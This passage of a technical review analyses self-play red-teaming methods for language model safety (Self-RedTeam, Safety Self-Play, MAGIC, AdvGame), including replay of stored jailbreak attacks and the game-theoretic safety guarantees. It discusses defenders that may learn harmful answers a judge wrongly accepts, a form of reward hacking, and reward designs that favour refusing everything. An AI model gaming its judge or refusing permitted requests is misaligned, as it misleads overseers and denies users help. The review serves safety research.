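| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Attack |
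| 5 | 1 | 0 | Attack |

Because one role's failure is the other's success, every game adds an item unless the response scores exactly 3.

Replay starts once each half of the store holds more than eight items. For a stored goal, the current model writes a new attack and then answers it. For a stored attack, it writes only a new answer. In both cases the current model writes the text that is rewarded, even if an earlier version wrote the attack. Replayed games add a third term to the objective, with the same weight on the attacker's part.

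The judge scores the new response, and the new reward replaces the old one. If the new reward is at least 0.5, the program removes the item from the store. This happens to a stored attack when the defender handles it better, and to a stored goal when a new attack on it scores at least 3, which becomes harder as the defender improves.

The threshold is lenient for the defender. A response that scores 3 earns 0.5, which is enough to remove the attack from the store, even though Wang and colleagues count a score of 3 or more as a successful attack when they test their finished models. A threshold of 0.75 for the defender would keep the attack in the store until the response scored 2 or lower.

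The program could also remove an attack too early by chance. If it draws one response per replay, a defender that still fails against an attack 40% of the time has a 60% chance of clearing it on the first replay.

Both halves of the store grew quickly and levelled off at about 80 items each around step 75. If the model plays eight new games per step, matching the batch size, it had played 600 by then. Unless a large share of those games scored exactly 3, most items added to the store were no longer in it. By the end of training, newer attacks had replaced all but a few difficult early ones in the defender's half.

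### Choosing what to replay

The program gives each stored item a priority and replays those with the highest values:

$$\text{priority}_i = (1 - \bar r_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the most recent reward for item $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in that half of the store, and $c = \sqrt{2}$. The first term is larger for items on which the model did badly, and the second is larger for items the program has seldom replayed.

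This is a version of the upper confidence bound rule, a standard way to divide effort between options that look good and options with little data. Wang and colleagues cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which uses a related rule to choose which moves to explore.

Suppose one half of the store holds 80 items. An item with a reward of 0.49, just under the threshold, that the program has never replayed has a priority of

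$$(1 - 0.49) + \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{1}} \approx 0.51 + 2.96 = 3.47$$

An item with a reward of 0 that the program has replayed three times has a priority of

$$(1 - 0) + \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{\frac{\ln 80}{4}} \approx 1 + 1.48 = 2.48$$

The nearly solved item goes first because it is new. In practice the gap is wider, since a single whole-number score can only leave stored items with rewards of 0 or 0.25:

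| Times replayed | Priority with reward 0 | Priority with reward 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.96 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.09 | 2.84 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 2.46 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 2.23 |

The program ranks all items it has not yet replayed ahead of those it has. This would be true of any store large enough for replay to start, so the rule works at first much like a queue for new failures. Difficulty matters more after a few replays. For example, an item with a reward of 0 and three replays scores 2.48, just ahead of one with a reward of 0.25 and two replays, which scores 2.46.

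Wang and colleagues define $N$ as the number of items in the store when they explain the formula, but as the total number of replays in their algorithm listing. The second definition is the usual one for this kind of rule. After 1,000 replays, it would give 4.23 for the item with a reward of 0.49 and 2.86 for the item replayed three times. The new item would still score higher, by a larger margin.

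The benefit of the rule for choosing stored items varied by model. On Qwen2.5 7B, attack success rates across six attack methods were 1.3% to 3.0% with the full system, 3.5% to 4.8% when the program chose stored items at random, and 4.3% to 5.8% with no store. But on a Mistral model, random choice did slightly better than the rule against three of the six methods. The evidence for keeping a store is therefore stronger than the evidence for this selection rule.

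### Set-up and publication

Wang and colleagues trained four chat models: Qwen2.5 7B, Vicuna 7B, Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model with 8 billion parameters. They used eight Nvidia A100 chips, a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and averaged their results over three runs. Training lasted three iterations. They don't define "iteration", but if it means one pass through the 5,000 goals, training took 1,875 steps.

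Safety Self-Play trains and tests its models with the same kind of graded judgement, so the test could miss the same kinds of harmful answer that the judge missed in training.

Liu and colleagues applied self-play to language model safety in Self-RedTeam, released in June 2025. In their January 2026 preprint, Wang and colleagues don't cite Self-RedTeam and incorrectly describe their own work as the first to do this. Their store of past failures is more likely to be new, since Self-RedTeam has nothing like it. They published the paper in *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026 with the same title and abstract, and the abstract doesn't include the claim to be first.

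### Training without harmless prompts

The 5,000 training goals come from a collection assembled from several safety datasets for another system, Jailbreak-R1. All the goals are harmful, and Wang and colleagues describe no harmless prompts in training. A defender that refused everything would score 1 and earn the full reward every time.

Self-RedTeam's harmless prompts reduce the reward for a defender that always refuses. With both game rewards set to 1, that defender averages about 1 per game, compared with 2 for one that handles both harmful and harmless prompts correctly.

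To reduce unnecessary refusals, Safety Self-Play would need both harmless prompts and a reward penalty for refusing them. The judge measures only how badly a response breaks the rules, so without the penalty, refusing a harmless question would still score 1. The store of past failures doesn't help either, because the defender's half contains only successful attacks, not harmless questions that the model wrongly refused.

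The defender's instructions may add to the pressure. Wang and colleagues write that the defender "is instructed to provide a safe refusal", whereas Self-RedTeam's defender gets a generic instruction that doesn't mention safety. They may not mean this literally, because they publish only the attacker's prompt, and in their formula the defender's only input is the attack. If the defender does get this instruction, the model practises refusing with a hint that it would not have in ordinary use.

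Training does not necessarily make the models refuse everything. They start as ordinary chat models that answer most questions, and a safe redirection receives the same reward as a refusal. In one over-refusal test, the trained models refused about a quarter of the safe questions. But if a model drifts towards refusing, nothing in the reward corrects this.

Constant refusal is a Nash equilibrium of Safety Self-Play's game, whatever the attacker does. Every attack on a defender that always refuses earns 0, so the attacker cannot gain by changing its strategy. The defender cannot gain either, because it already has the highest possible reward. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that constant refusal can also be an equilibrium in a simplified version of Self-RedTeam's game, but its argument requires an attacker that keeps to prompts on which the defender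 cannot expect to gain by answering.

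## What the Nash equilibrium theorem proves

Liu and colleagues base Self-RedTeam on the theorem that, if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the judge will rate the defender's response to any prompt as safe. The proof is short and essentially sound for the game it describes. But that game is simpler than the one used in training, and the theorem assumes an equilibrium without showing that training reaches one.

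### The theorem and its proof

In the simplified game, the judge gives each exchange one reward, $r(y_A, y_D)$, where $y_A$ is the attacker's prompt and $y_D$ is the defender's response. An unsafe response scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1. A plain refusal scores 0, because it is safe but unhelpful. Let $V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$ be the average reward when the attacker follows policy $\pi_A$ and the defender follows $\pi_D$. The attacker tries to lower this average and the defender tries to raise it:

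$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; V(\pi_A, \pi_D)$$

A pair $(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if the attacker cannot lower $V$ by changing its policy alone and the defender cannot raise $V$ by changing its own. Theorem 1 states that at any such pair, $r(y_A, \pi_D^*(y_A)) \geq 0$ for every prompt $y_A$. Only unsafe responses score below zero, so every response the defender gives at equilibrium is safe.

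The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender answers some prompt $y^0$ harmfully, for a reward of −1.
2. An attacker that sent only $y^0$ would bring the average reward down to −1. The equilibrium attacker has no better policy to switch to, so its own average must already be −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would average at least 0 against any attacker, including this one.
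4. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by refusing everything, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium. No such prompt $y^0$ can exist.

The same reasoning fits on one line, for any prompt $y$:

$$r(y, \pi_D^*(y)) \;\geq\; V(\pi_A^*, \pi_D^*) \;\geq\; V(\pi_A^*, \text{always refuse}) \;\geq\; 0$$

The first inequality holds because the attacker would not gain by switching to $y$, and the second because the defender would not gain by switching to refusal.

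The theorem covers even prompts that the attacker never sends, because the two players' rewards are exact opposites. When one player sees the other's move before replying, an equilibrium can often include bad replies to moves that never happen, since those replies don't reduce the player's reward. Here, a harmful answer to an unused prompt would give the attacker a reason to start using it.

The argument also holds approximately when the players are only near equilibrium. If neither player could improve its average reward by more than $\epsilon$, the first two inequalities would each loosen by $\epsilon$, and every prompt's reward would be at least $-2\epsilon$. In practice, nobody can measure $\epsilon$, because that would require finding the best possible jailbreak against the defender.

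The proof does not depend on shared weights. It changes one policy while holding the other fixed, so it applies equally to two separate models. If anything, sharing weights makes the proof harder to apply, because an update to the attacker may also change the defender. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer one shared model over two separate ones.

The theorem also doesn't show that self-play is necessary. A defender that refuses everything is safe on every prompt without training against an opponent, although Liu and colleagues write that fixing either player "voids the safety guarantee". Self-play is one way to look for a safe policy, and the theorem describes a property of the policy it finds if the search succeeds.

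### Refusals and the judge

The proof needs refusals to score at least zero and harmful responses to score below zero. Self-RedTeam's actual reward meets both conditions only if $r_{\text{harm}}$ is larger than $r_{\text{refusal}}$. If the two are equal, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge labels harmless scores zero, so a non-negative reward doesn't prove that a response is safe. If $r_{\text{refusal}}$ is larger, refusing everything can score below zero and the third step of the proof fails.

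The theorem also defines safety by the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge mistakes one kind of harmful answer for a helpful and safe one and gives it a reward of 1. A refusal earns only 0, so the defender's best policy is to give the harmful answer. The attacker gets no reward for exposing the mistake, because it scores −1 whenever the defender scores 1. The defender may therefore learn to give harmful answers that the judge wrongly accepts, and this behavior can persist at equilibrium.

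Liu and colleagues offer three checks that Self-RedTeam's gains are not simply a result of exploiting WildGuard:

- They trained Qwen2.5 7B with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and still evaluated it with WildGuard. The model did better on 8 of 11 measures than the version trained with WildGuard.
- Other judges scored the tests with adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model under attack, and attack success rates fell there too.
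- Four benchmarks use predefined labels instead of a guard model's verdict. The researchers report gains on all four, although Llama 3.1 8B's score on one of them, StrongREJECT, slipped from 97.1% to 95.8%.

These checks make it unlikely that the improvement comes only from exploiting one judge. The theorem requires much more, because if the judge consistently misses even one kind of harmful answer, a non-negative reward no longer guarantees that an answer is safe. Different judges may also miss the same harmful answers.

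### Faithful attackers and the extra rewards

The proof assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, and it leaves out Self-RedTeam's extra rewards for format and for faithfulness to the seed.

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues reply that the extra rewards act as constraints on the policies and leave the zero-sum game intact. They define a set $\mathcal{C}_A$ of valid attackers, which must follow the format and remain able to write harmless prompts, and a set $\mathcal{C}_D$ of valid defenders, which must follow the format and not refuse harmless requests. Each player then chooses only from its own set. Since nobody can enforce such rules exactly on a neural network, training replaces them with penalties:

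$$\text{Attacker: } \min_{\pi_A} \mathbb{E}[r] + \lambda\,\text{Reg}(\pi_A) \qquad \text{Defender: } \max_{\pi_D} \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\text{Reg}(\pi_D)$$

$\text{Reg}$ measures how far a policy breaks its rules, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the game penalises this. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the penalised game approaches the constrained one. The researchers say Theorem 1 "applies verbatim" to the constrained game.

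The proof does not work under the constraints, because they exclude both of the policies it relies on. A defender that refuses everything also refuses harmless requests, so it is outside $\mathcal{C}_D$. An attacker that always sends the same harmful prompt never writes a harmless one, so it is outside $\mathcal{C}_A$.

A small change repairs the proof. For a harmful prompt $y^0$, the attacker's deviation is to send $y^0$ for every harmful seed and keep its behaviour on harmless seeds. The defender's deviation is to refuse every harmful prompt and keep its other answers. Both deviations satisfy the constraints, and the original argument then works for the half of the game that starts from harmful seeds. For a harmless prompt, the same argument uses the harmless seeds and a defender that gives safe answers.

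The repaired guarantee still covers every prompt, but only because the faithfulness reward depends solely on the label. If the reward also required the attacker to stay on the seed's topic, as the attacker's instruction does, the guarantee would cover only acceptable rewrites of some seed, and not the other prompts a real user could send.

Even with the penalties, the trained game has almost the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, whatever the size of $\lambda$. The attacker's format and faithfulness rewards depend only on what the attacker writes, so subtracting them from the defender's reward would not change the defender's best policy. Similarly, the attacker has little influence over the defender's format reward, although an odd prompt might cause a formatting mistake. This argument is a stronger defence of treating the game as zero-sum than the appeal to very large penalties.

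The reply leaves out the KL penalty, which matters more for unusual attacks. Consider a prompt of 100 random tokens, to each of which the starting model gives a probability of about 1 in 20,000. With Self-RedTeam's $\beta$ of 0.01, an attacker that always sent this prompt would pay a penalty of

$$0.01 \times 100 \times \ln(20{,}000) \approx 9.9$$

If both game rewards are 1, the most an attacker can gain by turning a total failure into a total success is 4. Sending the prompt every time would leave the attacker worse off even if the prompt always worked, so the second step of the proof fails. An exact equilibrium would still cover the prompt, because the penalised attacker would send it with some tiny probability and the defender would gain slightly by handling it well. But the prompt would be far too rare to appear in training.

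Paulus and colleagues accept a similar limit in AdvGame, which trains two separate models. They consider only natural-language attacks and suggest filtering out other text based on how improbable it looks.

The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that unfold over several messages, because its game has only one prompt and one response. Liu and colleagues tested X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over a conversation. Its success rate against Qwen2.5 7B was 88% before self-play training and still 80% after.

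By the end of training, the defender gave harmless responses in nearly 100% of its games, which the researchers cite as evidence that the penalties are strong enough. That figure measures the defender only against its own attacker and the seeds. On WildJailbreak's ready-made jailbreaks, the trained Qwen2.5 7B still gave harmful answers 48.9% of the time. An attacker that copied those prompts would do far better than one that almost always loses, so a pair with these results is not at the equilibrium the theorem describes.

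### Safe on average or safe every time

MAGIC, the two-model system built by Wen and colleagues, comes with a rival theorem. The researchers object that Theorem 1 guarantees safety only on average. A language model samples its responses, so it can answer the same prompt safely one time and harmfully the next, whereas the original proof treats $\pi_D^*(y)$ as a single response. For a model that samples, the proof establishes only that

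$$\mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D^*(\cdot \mid y)}\,[\,r(y, y_D)\,] \geq 0$$

If a good safe answer earns 1 and a harmful one earns −1, a defender that answers harmfully half the time averages 0 and meets this condition.

Such a defender can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose there are only two prompts. $P$ is a plain harmful request, for which the best safe response is a refusal worth 0. $Q$ is a suspicious-sounding question with a good safe answer worth 1. The attacker always sends $P$.

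| Prompt | How often the attacker sends it | Defender's response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | Always | Always refuses | 0 |
| $Q$ | Never | Half good answers, half harmful ones | 0 |

The attacker gains nothing by switching to $Q$, because the average reward there is also 0, and the defender gains nothing by improving its answers to $Q$, because the attacker never sends it. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though a user who asked $Q$ would get a harmful answer half the time.

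The gap exists only when refusals score less than the best safe answers and the attacker can use a prompt like $P$. For $P$, the average guarantee rules out harm, because no safe response scores above 0 and even a small chance of a harmful one would make the average negative. If every prompt had a safe response that scored 1, the defender could guarantee an average of 1. At equilibrium, the responses to each prompt would then have to average 1, which would rule out harmful ones.

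Self-RedTeam's actual reward is close to this better case. Refusing a harmful prompt and properly answering a harmless one both earn the maximum, $r_{\text{harm}} + r_{\text{refusal}}$, so a defender that always responded correctly would earn the maximum on every prompt. With a perfect judge, and leaving aside the extra rewards and the KL penalty, an equilibrium defender would therefore have to respond correctly every time. This guarantee is stronger than Theorem 1 because it covers usefulness as well as safety. It requires every prompt to have a response that earns the maximum, and a single exception would give the attacker a new $P$ and weaken the guarantee for all the other prompts.

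The objection is even weaker against Safety Self-Play, where a refusal always earns the maximum reward. Every response at equilibrium must therefore get the judge's safest score, but a defender that refuses everything also meets this condition.

Always choosing the most likely words, as Liu and colleagues do in their safety tests, doesn't close the gap in the simplified game. Suppose a defender answers a prompt harmfully 40% of the time, always in the same words, and gives good, safe answers in many different wordings the rest of the time. Its average reward is 0.2, which satisfies the condition, but choosing the most likely words could produce the harmful answer every time.

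To rule out such cases, Wen and colleagues use a stricter definition called a subgame perfect Nash equilibrium. The defender must have the best possible policy for each prompt separately, whether or not the attacker sends it:

$$\pi_D^* \in \arg\max_{\pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y_D \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid y_A)}\,[\,r_D(y_A, y_D)\,] \quad \text{for all } y_A$$

The attacker then chooses the policy that does best against this defender. The definition excludes the example above, because the defender could do better on $Q$ by always giving the good answer.

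By the theorem, if every prompt has a refusal or other safe fallback worth at least 0, then every response the equilibrium defender might give, however rarely, also scores at least 0. If the defender ever gave a response that scored below the highest reward available for that prompt, it could raise its average by giving the best response instead. So it gives only top-scoring responses, which score at least as much as the fallback. The proof also assumes that a highest reward exists, which holds when responses have a maximum length, because there are then only finitely many of them.

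The assumption about rewards is no harder to meet than the one in Theorem 1. MAGIC's reward has the same harm and refusal terms as Self-RedTeam's, so the harm term again needs to be the larger of the two for a non-negative score to mean that a response is safe. The theorem also holds for any attacker reward, so it does not require a zero-sum game and still applies when MAGIC adds a format reward for the attacker.

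But the new definition requires much more of the defender. In Theorem 1, the defender only has to do well against the attacker it faces, and the attacker's search for weaknesses extends the guarantee to other prompts. MAGIC's theorem doesn't use the attacker to prove safety, because its definition already requires the defender to be optimal, and therefore safe, on every prompt. The theorem describes a safe defender precisely but gives little reason to think that training against an attacker will produce one.

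Wen and colleagues acknowledge that finding such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, and they approximate it by training one side at a time. The defender trains only on prompts from the current attacker, so the reward directly improves only its answers to those prompts. This training is closer to the ordinary Nash condition than to the stricter one.

### Should the two goals be opposites?

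Paulus and colleagues question whether the game should be zero-sum. In AdvGame, the defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones by giving safe information on a related subject. A gibberish response does neither, so an attacker whose rewards are exactly opposite to the defender's could win by provoking one. The researchers argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy for training to come close to the equilibrium.

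They instead give the attacker a specific mistake to aim for:

| Seed | What the defender should do | What a zero-sum attacker wants | What AdvGame's attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflect | Any poor deflection, including gibberish | Compliance with the request |
| Harmless | Comply | Any unhelpful response, including gibberish | Deflection |

AdvGame's attacker has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other. Its prompts must also keep the seed's meaning, and when two prompts are compared, a faithful one always beats an unfaithful one.

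Supporters of zero-sum rewards could answer that the gibberish problem depends on how the judge scores responses. WildGuard checks for harm and refusal, not quality, so it would probably label gibberish harmless and not a refusal. With both of Self-RedTeam's game rewards set to 1, each player would then get 0 if the defender answered a harmful prompt with gibberish. The attacker would get -2 if the defender refused and 2 if it gave a harmful answer. If the prompt were harmless, gibberish would count as a proper answer and the attacker would lose 2. In Safety Self-Play, the attacker should get nothing for gibberish, because it would not help the user do anything harmful.

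In these systems, the attacker has less reason to provoke gibberish than Paulus and colleagues suggest. But the defender can earn a good score for writing gibberish, so Self-RedTeam relies on the KL penalty and the supervised examples to keep its answers readable.

A second answer is that gibberish is a weakness like any other. A defender that responds to some prompt with gibberish could get a higher reward with a proper answer or deflection, so it would not respond that way at equilibrium. This is correct in theory, but in practice an attacker that has found an easy way to win may stop looking for jailbreaks, and the defender then spends its training learning to avoid gibberish.

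Giving up zero-sum rewards also weakens the theoretical guarantees less than Theorem 1 might suggest. Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has exactly one Nash equilibrium, at which the defender has the best policy for each prompt. This is possible because an attacker under a KL penalty never completely rules out a prompt that its reference model could write, so the defender has at least a slight reason to improve its answer to every such prompt. An ordinary Nash equilibrium of AdvGame then has the property that MAGIC's definition requires.

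The penalty on the defender has the opposite effect, because it keeps the defender from completely ruling out any harmful response that its own reference model could write. If a harmful response scores 2 less than a safe one, the best policy divides its odds relative to the safe one by $e^{2/\beta}$. That is about 7 when $\beta$ is 1 and about 500 million when $\beta$ is 0.1. The remaining risk is negligible with a small penalty but can be real with a large one.

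The uniqueness argument treats each policy as a table with a separate set of probabilities for each input, so that adjusting one set doesn't affect the others. In a neural network, an update that improves the response to one prompt can make the response to another worse. When the attacker and defender share weights, the same update can also change how the model attacks.

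## Whether training one shared network reaches an equilibrium

Theorem 1 describes a defender at equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training reaches one, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. In principle, a single network can represent both the attacker's and the defender's equilibrium strategies if it is large enough. The evidence that gradient updates will find such a network is much weaker, and some evidence suggests that they won't.

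### One network can hold both strategies

Suppose two language models, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, play each other, and a coin toss decides which of them attacks. Let $a$ and $d$ stand for the way $\pi$ behaves under the attacker's and defender's instructions, and $a'$ and $d'$ for the same behaviours of $\pi'$. As before, $V$ is the defender's average reward in a zero-sum game. The average reward for $\pi$ is then

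$$U(\pi, \pi') = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,V(a', d) - V(a, d')\,\big]$$

The first term is $\pi$'s reward as defender and the second is its reward as attacker. Swapping the two models only reverses the sign, so the game is symmetric, like a chess match in which a coin toss decides who plays White. Assigning roles at random makes any two-player zero-sum game symmetric in this way, however different the roles are.

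Suppose $(a^*, d^*)$ is an equilibrium of the original game, worth $v$ to the defender. The defender $d^*$ earns at least $v$ against any attacker, and no defender earns more than $v$ against $a^*$. A single model that plays both strategies therefore averages at least $\tfrac{1}{2}(v - v) = 0$ against every opponent. Conversely, an unbeatable model must contain an equilibrium pair, because if either role could do better by changing its strategy, an opponent that copied the model with only that change would win on average.

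The most that a model can lose in this symmetric game is its exploitability, the standard measure of distance from equilibrium. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define it as the average reward of the worst possible opponent when that opponent plays each role half the time:

$$\text{expl}(\pi_A, \pi_D) = \frac{\max_{\pi_D'} V(\pi_A, \pi_D') \;-\; \min_{\pi_A'} V(\pi_A', \pi_D)}{2}$$

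It is zero exactly when the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

Sharing weights therefore has no disadvantage in principle, provided the network can follow both the attacker's and the defender's strategies. This is plausible for a language model because the same weights already produce very different text when the instructions in the input change.

### Why gradient updates can circle

Learning can fail even when the equilibrium is simple. Consider a game in which the defender chooses $x$, the attacker chooses $y$, and the defender's reward is $f = xy$. The defender changes $x$ to increase $f$, and the attacker changes $y$ to decrease it. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, because if either number is nonzero, the other player can gain by changing their own number.

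Something like this could happen with borderline prompts, where the defender cannot tell harmful from harmless. Let $x$ be how strongly the defender leans towards refusing these prompts, and $y$ how far the harmful ones outnumber the harmless ones. When most are harmful, the defender learns to refuse, so $x$ rises. The attacker then gains by sending harmless prompts that look harmful, which lowers $y$. In response, the defender learns to refuse less often, so $x$ falls and harmful prompts start to work again.

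With a step size of $\eta$, both players follow their gradients:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\, y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta\, x_t$$

Squaring and adding these gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + \eta^2)(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

so every step takes the pair further from the equilibrium. With $\eta = 0.1$, the pair goes round once in about 63 steps, and after 200 steps its distance from the equilibrium has grown by a factor of $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$. Smaller steps slow the outward drift, but the pair still circles.

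A jailbreaking game has some protection against circling because the defender sees each prompt before it answers. If it could learn a separate response to every prompt, the best response to each would not depend on what else the attacker sent, so the defender would have no reason to revise old responses when the attacker changed its prompts. A neural network can't keep its responses separate, so circling becomes possible when the defender confuses harmful and harmless prompts, or when it forgets old attacks while learning new ones. Self-RedTeam's equal split of harmful and harmless seeds, and its reward for keeping a seed's label, limit how far the attacker can shift the mix of prompts, but they don't prevent forgetting.

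### When the two roles pull on the same weights

Suppose a single parameter $w$ serves as both $x$ and $y$. The defender's gradient is $y = w$, and the attacker's is $-x = -w$. The updates cancel, so $w$ stays where it started. At $w = 1$ both players could still gain by changing, so the game is not at equilibrium even though $w$ has stopped moving.

In other games, a shared parameter settles between the two players' best choices. If $f = -(x-1)^2 + (y+1)^2$, the defender should always choose $x = 1$ and the attacker should always choose $y = -1$, but a single parameter used for both moves to 0, which is wrong for both players.

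Real networks lie between one parameter and two, because the instruction changes some of the computation but not all of it. To imitate this, let $s$ be a shared part and $d$ a part whose effect depends on the role:

$$x = s + k d, \qquad y = s - k d$$

The number $k$ sets how much the instruction separates the roles. Applying the gradients of $f = xy$ to $s$ and $d$ gives

$$s_{t+1} = s_t - 2\eta k\, d_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = d_t + 2\eta k\, s_t$$

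This is the same circling motion at a speed set by $k$. At $k = 0.5$, the motion matches the case with separate parameters. At $k = 0.1$, a full turn takes about 314 steps, and the loop grows by only 4% in 200 steps. Here, partial sharing slows the cycle but doesn't remove it, so a short training run might look steady only because it ended before the cycle finished. Liu and colleagues stopped Self-RedTeam's training after 200 steps of a 300-step schedule.

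For a full-sized network, let $g_D$ and $g_A$ be the changes to the weights that the defender's and attacker's rewards call for. After an update in the direction $g_D + g_A$, the defender's reward against the current attacks changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\big(\lVert g_D \rVert^2 + g_D \cdot g_A\big)$$

The first term is the defender's progress from its own training. The second is the effect of the attacker's training on the defender, which is negative if the two conflict and positive if learning to attack also helps the model defend. This effect would be zero if the roles shared no weights. Researchers could measure it during training by computing the two roles' gradients separately on the same batch.

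Results from Llama 3.1 8B are indirect evidence of interference. Liu and colleagues sampled thousands of rewritten prompts from copies of each model saved between steps 100 and 200, and had another language model identify refusals. Llama's attacker refused 25.27% of the time, compared with under 0.11% for all three sizes of Qwen. Liu and colleagues conclude that Llama's safety training carries over into the attacker role through the shared weights.

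Part of the leak may come from what the defender learns during the game. The abliterated copy of Llama began with most of its refusals removed, yet its attacker still refused 7.21% of the time. Liu and colleagues take the drop from 25.27% to 7.21% as a sign that training partly corrects the problem, but the two figures come from different starting models, not from one model before and after training. They also describe a checkpoint whose attacker had begun refusing at step 200. The benchmark averages reported with it match those of the abliterated copy, so this attacker probably started with few refusals and acquired more. Measuring the attacker's refusal rate before training would show how much of the leak arose during the game.

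Whatever their source, these refusals are hard to reconcile with an equilibrium. Without the format term, and with Self-RedTeam's other reward values all at 1, an attacker that refuses a harmful seed receives a reward of −3, while a faithful attempt receives −1 even when the defender handles it perfectly. The KL penalty is too weak to offset this difference. If the starting model refused 90% of the time, the minimum KL penalty for removing every refusal would be $0.01 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.023$. Unless nearly all of the refusals came from harmless seeds, Llama's attacker could have increased its reward by changing its strategy while the defender's stayed fixed, and training had not yet produced that change.

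### Evidence from board and card games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with Self-RedTeam, tests role-sharing more cleanly because the rules of the game decide who wins. One language model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and a simple trading game, with its side specified in the prompt. Training updates all the model's weights online, using rewards that always sum to zero.

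SPIRAL gives each role in each game its own baseline, a running average of past rewards:

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\, b + 0.05\, R, \qquad A = R - b$$

Here $R$ is the reward from the latest game and $A$ is the advantage. SPIRAL's calculation has the same purpose as Self-RedTeam's role-specific normalisation, but it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

Training broke down without these baselines. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on mathematics tests fell from 35% to 12% at around step 150. The updates became erratic and then almost vanished after step 200, leaving the model at a point that was no use to either player, as in the one-parameter game. With the baselines, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the updates remained steady. This is good evidence that opposed roles can destabilise shared weights, and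 that a simple correction can prevent it.

It is weaker evidence about equilibrium. Liu, Yu and colleagues also matched the model against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier:

| Training step | Win rate against itself 16 steps earlier | Win rate of a model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, against that opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.3% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.7% | 37.5% |
| 384 | 50.9% | 62.5% |

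The paper interprets the near-even results as a sign that self-play keeps the opponent challenging, whereas a model trained against a fixed opponent learns to exploit it. This is reasonable, and self-play also led to larger gains on reasoning tests. But a model that had stopped improving, or was cycling through the same strategies, could produce the same win rates.

In the game $f = xy$, a learner that spirals away from the equilibrium always beats its version from 16 steps earlier but loses to its version from 47 steps earlier, if the two versions take turns in each role. Each version has learned to beat recent versions but can no longer beat older ones. Rudolph and colleagues object to head-to-head results in such games for this reason, comparing the problem to rock-paper-scissors.

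Games against an outside opponent avoid part of the problem. Averaged over the three training games and three new ones, SPIRAL's model won 59.5% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, up from 18.7% before training. The model clearly learned to play better, though games against a single opponent may not expose its worst weaknesses. Kuhn poker would allow a much stricter test, because the game is small enough for a computer to calculate the exact best reply to any strategy, and therefore the model's exploitability.

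### Remedies and their guarantees

Game theorists have known about circling for decades, and one of their remedies is fictitious play. It trains each player against the average of all its past opponents, so the player can't forget how to beat the old ones. In each round, a player finds a best response, the strategy that does best against that average. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of these best responses approaches an equilibrium, although the latest one may not.

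Averaging also helps in the game $f = xy$. Starting from $x = y = 1$ with separate parameters and a step size of 0.1, the pair reaches about (3.66, −1.13) after 200 steps, but the average of its positions along the way is about (0.11, 0.13). With a fixed step size, the loop eventually grows too large for plain averaging to work, which is one reason the formal guarantees require best responses or carefully chosen step sizes.

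A second approach keeps a population of strategies. The double oracle method restricts each player to the strategies found so far, solves that smaller game for its equilibrium mixture, and adds a best response to the mixture. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, replace the exact best response with one trained by reinforcement learning. If the best responses are exact, the mixture approaches an equilibrium. OpenAI's GPT-Red uses a population of defenders but does not solve for an equilibrium mixture.

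The third approach is a pull towards a reference policy. Magnetic mirror descent, from Sokota and colleagues (2023), chooses each new policy by

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi}[\,q(A)\,] - \alpha\, \text{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \frac{1}{\eta}\, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

Here $q(A)$ is the value of action $A$, $\rho$ is the reference policy, or "magnet", and $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull toward $\rho$. The last term limits the size of each step. Munos and colleagues apply a related idea to language models in Nash-MD, where the policy trains against a mixture of itself and a reference model.

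A pull of strength $\alpha$ towards zero changes the updates in the two-number game to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta(y_t - \alpha x_t), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - \eta(x_t + \alpha y_t)$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium now changes by a factor of $(1 - \eta\alpha)^2 + \eta^2$ at each step. With $\eta = \alpha = 0.1$ this factor is 0.9901, so the pair spirals inward and after 200 steps is at 37% of its original distance. The pull $\alpha$ has to be strong enough for the step size. At $\eta = 0.1$ it must exceed about 0.05, and with a pull of 0.01 the distance would still more than double over the same 200 steps.

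The choice of reference also affects where training settles. If the pull is towards (1, 1), the pair converges near (0.11, −0.09), the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included rather than the original game. Researchers can reduce this error by weakening the pull over time or by moving the reference along with the policy.

| Remedy | What approaches an equilibrium | Nearest equivalent in a one-model system |
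|---|---|---|
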